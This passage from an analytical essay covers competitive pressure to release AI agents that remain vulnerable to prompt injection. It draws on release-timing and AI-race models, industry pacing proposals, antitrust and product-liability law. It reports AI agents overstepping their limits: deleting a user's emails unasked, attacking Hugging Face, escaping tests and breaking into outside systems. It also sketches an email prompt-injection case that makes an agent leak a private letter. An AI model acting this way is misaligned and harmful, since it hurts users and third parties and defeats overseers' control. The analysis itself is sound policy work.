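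A developer that cannot measure s1 can still calculate how high it must be for release to be the better choice. With the example's benefit, harm and s0, s1 must be above 0.325. At that threshold, the average wait for a solution would fall from five years to about three. Before launch, the developer could publish the threshold and its evidence that release would shorten the wait by about two years.

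## How competition changes the decision

The simple model of waiting and release leaves out competitors. A developer counts customers who go to a competitor as a loss from waiting, even if those customers get a similar product. An old rule for software testing shows how much earlier this can lead the developer to launch.

### When to stop testing

Around 1980, the software researchers Kazu Okumoto and Amrit Goel asked how long a company should test a program before selling it. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) describes their two policies, one based on cost and the other on reliability. Both assume that testers find many faults at first and fewer later, because fewer are left. If a program starts with a faults and testers find them at a weekly rate b, the expected number left after t weeks is

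faults left = a × e^(−bt)

A fault costs more to deal with after release than before, but each week of testing delays the product. Under the cost policy, the developer should stop when another week of testing would save no more than it costs:

b × (extra cost per fault) × (faults left) = weekly cost of delay

Suppose a program has 100 faults, testers find 10% of the remaining ones each week, each fault found after release costs an extra 10, and delay costs 20 a week. At first, a week of testing finds about ten faults and saves about 100. When 20 faults are left, a week of testing finds about two and saves about 20, which only just covers the cost of delay. The developer reaches this point after about 16 weeks.

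If a rival's launch doubles the cost of delay to 40 a week, the developer should stop after about nine weeks, with 40 faults left for users, twice as many as without the rival's launch. Even without a rival, a developer that pays only half the cost of each later fault, because its customers bear the rest, would also stop after about nine weeks. If both conditions apply, it would stop after about two weeks, with 80 faults left.

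This pressure has less effect under the reliability policy. A developer that has decided to release its product only once it has no more than 20 faults will test for 16 weeks whatever its rival does, unless the developer lowers that standard.

The rule does not apply to an open problem, because more testing does not remove the problem. Suppose prompt injection will cost 500 whenever the developer releases the product. This adds 500 to the total cost of every possible release date, so the date with the lowest total is still 16 weeks, and would be even if the cost were five million. The developer can use the rule to decide when to stop looking for ordinary bugs, but whether to release at all depends on the earlier comparison of harm, benefit and speed of solution. Release pressure can still do harm, because permissions and filters that limit prompt injection take weeks to build, and a developer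 in a hurry may build fewer of them.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

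Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for nothing, which costs it ε/n. Neither raising nor lowering safety helps when the two amounts are equal, at

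s = μ/(e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
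| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More teams and more hostility between them usually make a disaster more likely. Large differences in capability make it less likely, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety precautions to stay ahead.

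The model fits AI products only loosely. It assumes a single winner, but several companies can sell agents at once, so coming second is less of a loss than the model implies. In the model, safety only slows a team down, but in practice some customers will pay for a more reliable product. The model also assumes that the winning team suffers fully from any disaster it causes. A company whose agent leaks a customer's emails may lose much less than the customer does, which makes real companies more willing to take risks than the teams in the model.

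### Launches that followed a rival's

The best-known case is Google's response to ChatGPT. Google announced its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021, but by late 2022 the public could try it only through a restricted demonstration app. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, had told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers, among other problems, could damage its reputation.

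Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. An advertisement for Bard contained a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public in March.

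These public events make it likely that ChatGPT led Google to launch earlier, though they don't establish when Google would have launched without it. Accounts of what happened inside the companies rest largely on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that a Google manager had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard unready. The manager said she had passed the question to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because its executives feared a rival would launch a chatbot first.

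One possible rival, Anthropic, has said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic therefore held back a working chatbot until other companies' launches had removed much of the reason to do so.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some of the paper's eight unnamed sources blamed competition. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, stated in its report on OpenAI's o3 model that it had done its testing in a relatively short time. This confirms that one outside tester had limited time, but does not show that competition was the reason.

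OpenClaw set off another wave of launches in early 2026. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, Nvidia introduced NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more secure, the same week Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets people start tasks on their computers from a phone. Perplexity and the data company Snowflake also announced agents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said every company needed an "OpenClaw strategy". Tech Brew's *The race to create the new, safer OpenClaw* reports that Meta bought Moltbook and that Google moved its browser-agent team towards coding agents.

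In China the response was faster and had official support. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) describes nearly 1,000 people queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in March to have OpenClaw installed. Tencent, MiniMax and Moonshot released their own agents, and a district of Shenzhen offered grants of up to 10 million yuan to one-person companies. Bloomberg then reported that the authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies against installing OpenClaw on work devices. The next day, SenseTime announced that it had connected its office assistant to OpenClaw.

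Not all of these launches were responses to OpenClaw. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, in January, before most people had heard of OpenClaw, and Axios reports that Cowork's success drew more users to OpenClaw. Many later products also competed on safety. Their makers had seen what went wrong with OpenClaw and offered businesses more restricted products.

A delay also probably would not have cost these companies much at the time. Tech Brew reports that Perplexity's Comet browser peaked at 2.8 million weekly users, compared with 900 million for ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's browser agent had fallen below one million. Under the testing rule, having few users means losing little revenue for each week of delay. The companies may have worried more about their position in a future market, which is much harder to measure and easier to exaggerate.

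### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI is one of two companies that have written competition into their safety policies. In April 2025, it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

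Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it changed the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. In an essay the month before the change, Amodei wrote that the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus" on the risks of AI acting on its own, and that the only solution was legislation (quoted in Lockwood).

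Both policies cover catastrophic risks, so they do not govern the release of an agent that is merely unreliable. But they are better evidence of release pressure than anonymous accounts of rushed testing, because the companies published them. A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the public may end up with the careless one's product. However, if every developer adopts such a clause, the least cautious one can loosen everyone's standards.

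### Where competition improves safety

Competition can also make companies fix faults sooner. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and Telang (2010) studied vulnerabilities that several software vendors shared. Vendors released patches faster when more of their direct rivals had the same fault. They were also faster when more vendors in other markets had it, perhaps because one vendor's patch reveals the fault in the other vendors' products.

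Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found the opposite effect in science. In *Race to the Bottom*, they studied biologists who compete to be first to publish the structure of a protein. A public database records objective measures of each structure's quality. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and scientists completed their structures faster but at lower quality. The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

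These findings are compatible because they concern different stages. Vendors patch a product after release, when customers know about a fault and can compare how vendors respond. The biologists were deciding how long to work before publishing, when most of the reward went to whoever finished first. Competition could therefore lead a company to release an AI product too early and then to improve it quickly. Competition does less to improve a product after release when the problem is unsolved, since no company can win customers by being first with a patch that nobody knows how to write, although companies can still compete to lower the success rate of attacks.

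AI companies have long used safety to attract customers. *Inside Google DeepMind's effort to understand its own creations* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that OpenAI's competitors hoped safety would persuade clients to switch, because businesses feared embarrassment from models that made mistakes. By September 2026, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to appear more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable model.

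Both companies also accepted delays in 2026. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman confirmed that OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, reports that Anthropic pushed back its releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A simple race model, in which each company cuts safety until it gains nothing from further cuts, would not predict these delays.

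The delays are consistent with strong pressure to release. They lasted weeks rather than years and mostly followed serious incidents, when going ahead could have damaged a company more than waiting. The two leading companies were also slowing down in the same months, so each had less to lose by delaying. In the testing example, halving the loss from each week of delay, from 20 to 10, extends testing from 16 weeks to about 23 and leaves 10 faults instead of 20.

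### "Someone else will release it anyway"

People often defend a release by saying that a rival would soon offer the same thing. Jan Wuppermann of NTT Data told Gordon that he often hears a similar thought from users in China: "It's there anyway, I may as well use it." The argument has some force, because a second faulty product may add less harm than the first.

Suppose a rival's agent has a million users, and prompt injection harms one in 200 of them each month, or 5,000 people. A second company releases an equally faulty agent, which takes 800,000 users from the rival and attracts 200,000 people who had no agent before. The number of people harmed each month rises from 5,000 to 6,000. If the new agent were half as likely to be hijacked, the number would fall to 3,500, and releasing the agent would cause less harm than withholding it.

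But the same reasoning weakens the main argument for release. If a rival's product already exposes the problem and its findings are shared, researchers learn less from a second release. In the earlier example, release was worthwhile because it raised the yearly rate of solution from 0.20 to 0.45. If the rival's release had already raised the rate to 0.40, the highest acceptable ratio of harm to benefit would fall from 2 to about 1.1. The developer would then have to withhold a product that did 1.5 times as much harm as good. A developer who claims that its product adds no danger because a similar one is available cannot consistently claim that people will learn a great deal more from its release.

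How much a second company can learn from the first company's release depends largely on whether the first shares what it finds. Anyone could study OpenClaw's code and published advisories, so Nvidia and Anthropic could learn from its faults without repeating them. OpenAI described how it attacked Atlas but did not publish success rates, so its rivals learned less. A second company may also need to test a new design itself, since a fault in how its agent handles permissions will not appear in anyone else's product. It could do much of that testing in a limited release.

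It is also often uncertain whether someone else will release the product. Steinberger thought the large companies would have been too worried to make OpenClaw. If so, he could not have defended its release by saying they would have made it anyway. However, Cowork's appearance in January suggests that a more cautious version was only weeks away. Even when a rival does release one, the delay can be useful. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude in 2022 did not stop chatbots from reaching the public, but it may have given other companies a few more months without a reason to hurry.

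### Proposals for joint limits

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by continuing whatever the others do. An open letter from July 2026, reprinted by Clark, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to help build ways to control the pace. Fortune reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed it. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards. In an essay on OpenAI's site, he wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but wanted broader action.

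Amodei published a more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, sets out its three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each company, with access much like an employee's. They check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards. A model that reached a certain capability, for example, would have to pass certain safety tests before further development or release. They might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI.
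3. Governments extend the limits to other countries, including China, with inspections to check compliance.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and that OpenAI promised to match it. The pressure to release would not decrease until the second step, when no company would lose customers to a rival that had accepted the same limit.

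American antitrust law can make it difficult for competitors to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids unreasonable agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those that simply restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge others by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight warns that a promise to slow down together could fall into the first category, while joint safety research would be easier to defend if each company set its own timetable. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, is more hopeful, arguing that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

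Within eight days of Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

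Other critics share this suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic from new companies and open-source models. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, similarly argued that a large laboratory can absorb fixed costs that a firm with many small custom models cannot. Rules that applied only above a certain level of capability would answer part of this objection, but they would not cover smaller models that people can download and modify, which worry many safety advocates.

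In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but does not think the industry can police itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The most important weakness of the first step is probably that an evaluator who finds a fault can report it but cannot delay the launch.

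Pachocki made a narrower proposal on 22 November. He wanted developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better), and to agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could monitor AI better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, the logarithm of that score, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. OpenAI expects further major capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

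Altman supported the idea, and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he linked it to the companies' existing promises to develop common safety standards. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that Pachocki thought it urgent because AI might help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and these might outpace improvements in monitoring.

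Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses of the perplexity score, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows how low the score can go. Training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). OpenAI measured its own scores on private code, so outsiders cannot check them. Pachocki suggested a successor to current monitoring methods as one possible milestone, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he did not settle how to measure a milestone or who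 would verify it. He also set no first limit and no date.

Publishing the scores could increase competitive pressure at first. Pachocki accepted that the scores show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams often take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. Publishing the scores would reduce risk only if it led to an agreement that the companies kept.

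A perplexity limit would do little about the faults in AI agents, because it would apply mainly to base models, and a developer can train both a reliable agent and an unreliable one from the same base. For prompt injection, a joint limit on how often skilled attackers succeed in a shared test would be more useful. Every company would have to meet the limit before release, but companies could still compete on how quickly they met it.

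On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay that relied more on law. According to Ya Libnan, he suggested mandatory risk assessments and audits, government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. By early December, Congress had passed no new laws in response, and Trump had rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

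The companies' only joint commitment is the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", which covers one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The published terms do not require any company to delay a product that fails.

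## Who bears the harm, and who may decide

The White House accord is an agreement between the US government and six companies. Users of AI agents did not sign it, and neither did the people who write to them. Developers may reply that users accept the risk when they install the product. How far that justifies a release depends on who suffers the harm and what they knew beforehand.

### Whose consent counts

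Consent is most convincing when someone understands a risk, could easily refuse it and is the only person it threatens. A programmer comes close to meeting these conditions if she reads OpenClaw's security notes, installs the agent on a spare computer and opens a new email account for it. If an attacker wipes the machine, she loses only what she chose to risk. Even her consent has limits, because she knew about prompt injection but not about bugs that nobody had found yet.

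Many users know much less. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes students and office workers as a growing share of OpenClaw's users. In one example, a user asks the agent to organise and archive old emails, and it classifies many as expired and deletes them without asking. The user may have read that AI makes mistakes, but is unlikely to have guessed that asking the agent to organise emails could lead it to delete them.

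Zheng and colleagues explain seven kinds of risk in plain language and offer a skill that adjusts OpenClaw's security settings automatically. This may help beginners, but they first have to decide which skills to trust, and even specialist tools give conflicting results on that. Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which three scanners checked 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. More than 80% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one of the three scanners.

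Third parties have not consented to the risk at all. Suppose a man emails his sister about an illness, and her AI agent reads the email. Hidden text in another email then makes the agent forward his message to a stranger. The brother saw no warning and may not know that his sister has an agent. She cannot accept the risk for him or ask permission from everyone who might write to her.

Imposing a risk on people without their consent can be acceptable. Drivers do this to strangers, and most countries allow it because driving is useful, but they make drivers pass a test and carry insurance that pays victims. A developer whose product endangers third parties similarly needs some justification besides its users' consent, such as a very low risk or reliable compensation.

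### Research previews and expert-only installation

Anthropic called its browser agent a "research preview" during the pilot, and OpenAI called Atlas's agent mode experimental. Experts know from such a label to expect faults, but beginners learn much less from it, since nothing in the words "research preview" suggests that a stranger can give the agent orders by email. Some users may even take the label as a chance to try something before everyone else, and the people they correspond with never see it.

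Steinberger's difficult installation required more of people than a label does, but it did not keep beginners out for long. The crowd outside Tencent's headquarters included students and retirees, and Gordon reports that the company's engineers installed OpenClaw for them. Other engineers charged 500 yuan (about $72) to install it on site, and charged again to remove it for customers who changed their minds. These customers could skip the reading Steinberger had wanted them to do.

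A company that controls access to its product could enforce such a barrier better than someone who publishes open-source code, for example by requiring users to pass a short test on prompt injection. Even with a perfect barrier, third parties would not have consented, because a security expert's inbox also contains other people's messages. But an expert is more likely to keep the agent away from that inbox, which lowers the risk to those people.

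### US law on products that nobody can make safe

If third parties cannot consent, the law can at least give them a right to compensation. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Courts often draw on the restatements of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that summarises the law and proposes improvements. A restatement becomes binding only when a court or legislature adopts it.

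InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reproduces the main rule of Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under this rule, a commercial seller must pay if a product sold in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user physically harms users, consumers or their property. Liability is strict, so the seller must pay even if it took every possible care.

Comment k, a note attached to the section, makes an exception for unavoidably unsafe products, which are useful products that nobody yet knows how to make safe for their intended use (Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, *Comment k*, 2002). Such a product is not defective if the seller prepares it properly and gives a proper warning. The main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could do serious damage but prevented a disease that was always fatal. The exception also covers some experimental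 drugs whose safety nobody can yet guarantee, if experience so far justifies selling them.

An agent vulnerable to prompt injection seems to fit comment k, since its developer knows about a danger that nobody can remove. But the benefit has to justify the danger, and saving an hour of office work justifies much less than preventing death from rabies. Comment k also notes that many of these drugs legally require a prescription, so a doctor who understands the risk has to approve their use. Nobody does this for OpenClaw's users. An agent can also harm people who don't use it, for example by leaking a stranger's letter, while a vaccine's side effects mostly harm the person who takes it.

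Courts have mostly applied the exception to medicines, as Hoffman observed in *Unavoidably Unsafe Products* (1993). Some states also set a demanding condition. In Arkansas, according to Bates and Jackson (2023), the exception applies only if no feasible alternative design would achieve the product's purpose at less risk. In *Generic Product Risks*, Joseph Page argued against comment k altogether. He found it too ambiguous to settle who should pay for dangers that come from a product's design or nature rather than from a mistake in making one copy. Prompt injection is such a danger, because every copy of the agent is vulnerable to it.

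The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, published in 1998, replaced section 402A, although some state courts still use the older rule. Under the newer rule, a design is generally defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The injured person normally must show that such a design was available.

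A claimant may be unable to show an alternative design if the problem is unsolved. If the complaint is that the model confuses instructions with data, no one can point to a broadly useful model that never does. A developer might then escape liability for a fault that nobody can fix, while another pays for a fault that it could easily have fixed. The newer restatement allows for liability without an alternative design for very dangerous products with little value, such as exploding cigars, but a useful agent would probably not qualify.

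A claimant would have a stronger case if they complained about the missing protections around the model. Suppose a malicious email makes an agent delete someone's files. The claimant could argue that ordinary software should have blocked the deletion until the user confirmed it. Such software exists, and hidden text cannot make it skip the confirmation. The developer might answer that an agent that keeps stopping to ask is a different and less useful product, so the case could depend on how the court defines the agent's purpose. If a warning omitted the danger, the claimant would have a separate argument.

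Courts have yet to settle much of this. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That was an early ruling in one case, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether vulnerability to prompt injection makes an agent defective. Product liability also mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so someone whose agent leaks private letters or sends money to a criminal would probably have to rely on other law, such as negligence or consumer protection.

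### EU law from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) also makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, even if nobody proves they were careless. It applies to products first supplied in the EU from 9 December 2026, so it does not cover Atlas, which OpenAI launched and closed before then. An agent released earlier may be covered if an update changes it substantially.

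The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product. Its preamble explicitly includes AI systems and covers software whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a security weakness can make a product defective. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

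Under the EU directive, manufacturers have a defence if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Prompt injection probably falls outside this defence, because researchers had publicly described the fault years before the directive applied. A claimant suing the maker of a later agent could cite Stuckey's statement at the launch of Atlas that the problem was unsolved. Comment k can protect a seller when nobody knows how to remove a danger, but the EU defence applies only if nobody could have discovered it. Member states may also remove the EU defence for some products.

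A known fault does not necessarily make an agent defective. A developer could argue that everyone knows agents are vulnerable, so the public is not entitled to expect one that resists every attack. Publicity about prompt injection might therefore weaken a developer's defence while strengthening its claim that the product was never defective. The claimant could reply that this publicity is only a warning, and that a warning does not cure a defect. European courts have not yet decided such a case under the new directive.

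Some other rules favour people injured by agents. Anyone who suffers a covered kind of personal harm can claim compensation, even if they never used the product. The manufacturer cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability, or pay less because a criminal's attack contributed to the damage. But a court may reduce the payment if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by switching off a sandbox. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, the claimant may only have to show that one is likely, without explaining how the AI works.

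But the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss, and leaves out many of the losses a hijacked agent is most likely to cause.

| What a defective agent does | Whether the directive covers it |
|---|---|
| Permanently deletes a user's family photographs | Yes |
| Deletes photographs that the user can restore from a free backup | Probably nothing to compensate |
| Deletes a self-employed translator's work files | No, because they are professional data |
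| Sends a friend's private letter to a stranger | Not by itself, though data-protection law may help |
| Sends the user's savings to a criminal | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw would almost certainly have qualified for this exemption when it was a weekend project. If a company builds the same code into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in that code, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. The preamble presumes that non-profit organisations supply such software non-commercially, unless the circumstances show otherwise. A court might have to consider whether this presumption holds for OpenClaw, since companies lend it engineers and use the agent in their own businesses.

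An injured person might instead sue the company whose model the agent used. The preamble to the European Union's law allows claims against the maker of a defective component, even if someone else added it to the product, as long as the component is a product in its own right. It is also an open question whether a model counts as such a product when a volunteer's software reaches it over the internet.

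### Warnings and restrictions from governments

Compensation comes after the harm, but governments can also warn people or restrict a product beforehand. China's national cybersecurity authorities and IT ministry issued warnings about OpenClaw, according to Dawn. Meanwhile, local governments were paying people to build on it. Wuxi, for example, offered up to 5 million yuan for advances in robotics and industry that used the agent, Gordon reports.

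Government agencies and state-owned companies were reportedly warned against installing OpenClaw on work devices. The warning could also protect citizens whose records those bodies hold, but it did not protect people who wrote to someone running the agent at home.

The US government went further in June 2026, when it interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 days after the model came out. Some accounts wrongly suggest that it delayed the launch. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of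 a jailbreak. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found the jailbreak.

Anthropic complied but objected to the standard. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports the company's view that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that applying this standard everywhere would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its objection is a problem for any regulator that demands a complete solution, since the same rule would keep every competing model off the market too.

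The government let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. NDTV Profit reports that neither side described any technical changes, so the public cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed the weakness or the government decided to accept it.

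The law was also an odd fit, because export controls restrict who may receive a technology and have little to do with whether a product is safe for its users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of these controls on AI and advises companies to consider how they would check their users' nationality.

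GPT-5.6 is a clearer case of a government delaying a release. In June, Fortune (2026) reports, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider launch. Then, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the number at around 20 and reports that the government was approving each customer. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The company hoped for a broad release within weeks and did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". Altman wrote on X that he supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA.

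Both American cases were mainly about dangerous capability and the safeguards meant to contain it. They show how quickly a government can act, but they set no standard for lesser failures, such as an agent deleting its user's emails.

### Lawsuits to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups asked a California court to go much further. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Nagle reports in *Just the Docs* that the groups want the court to bar the companies from building or deploying any system more capable than their most advanced current models, and to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own.

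The suit makes a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unlawful interference with the health, safety or property of the community. It does not seek compensation for a faulty product. A nuisance claim suits third-party harm because it concerns the public rather than customers. As evidence, the groups cite cases in which AI agents escaped tests and broke into outside systems, and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. The groups also have to show that they suffered a loss themselves. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press story, reports that they claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat.

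These are allegations, and the court had not ruled on them when the suit was reported. Even if the groups won everything they sought, companies could keep selling today's agents while prompt injection remains unsolved. A freeze would prevent new models from adding to the danger, but it might also delay a more resistant model that would make agents safer.

State governments have made narrower requests. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still pending in November. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had coached people to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure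 that the AI follows human values.

### Developers, users or regulators

Developers have the best information about their products and can usually act fastest. OpenAI had test results for GPT-6.1 Astra that no outsider had seen, and it shelved the model without a court order. It also withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But a developer profits from each new user while other people bear much of the harm, so even an honest developer has an incentive to underestimate the risk.

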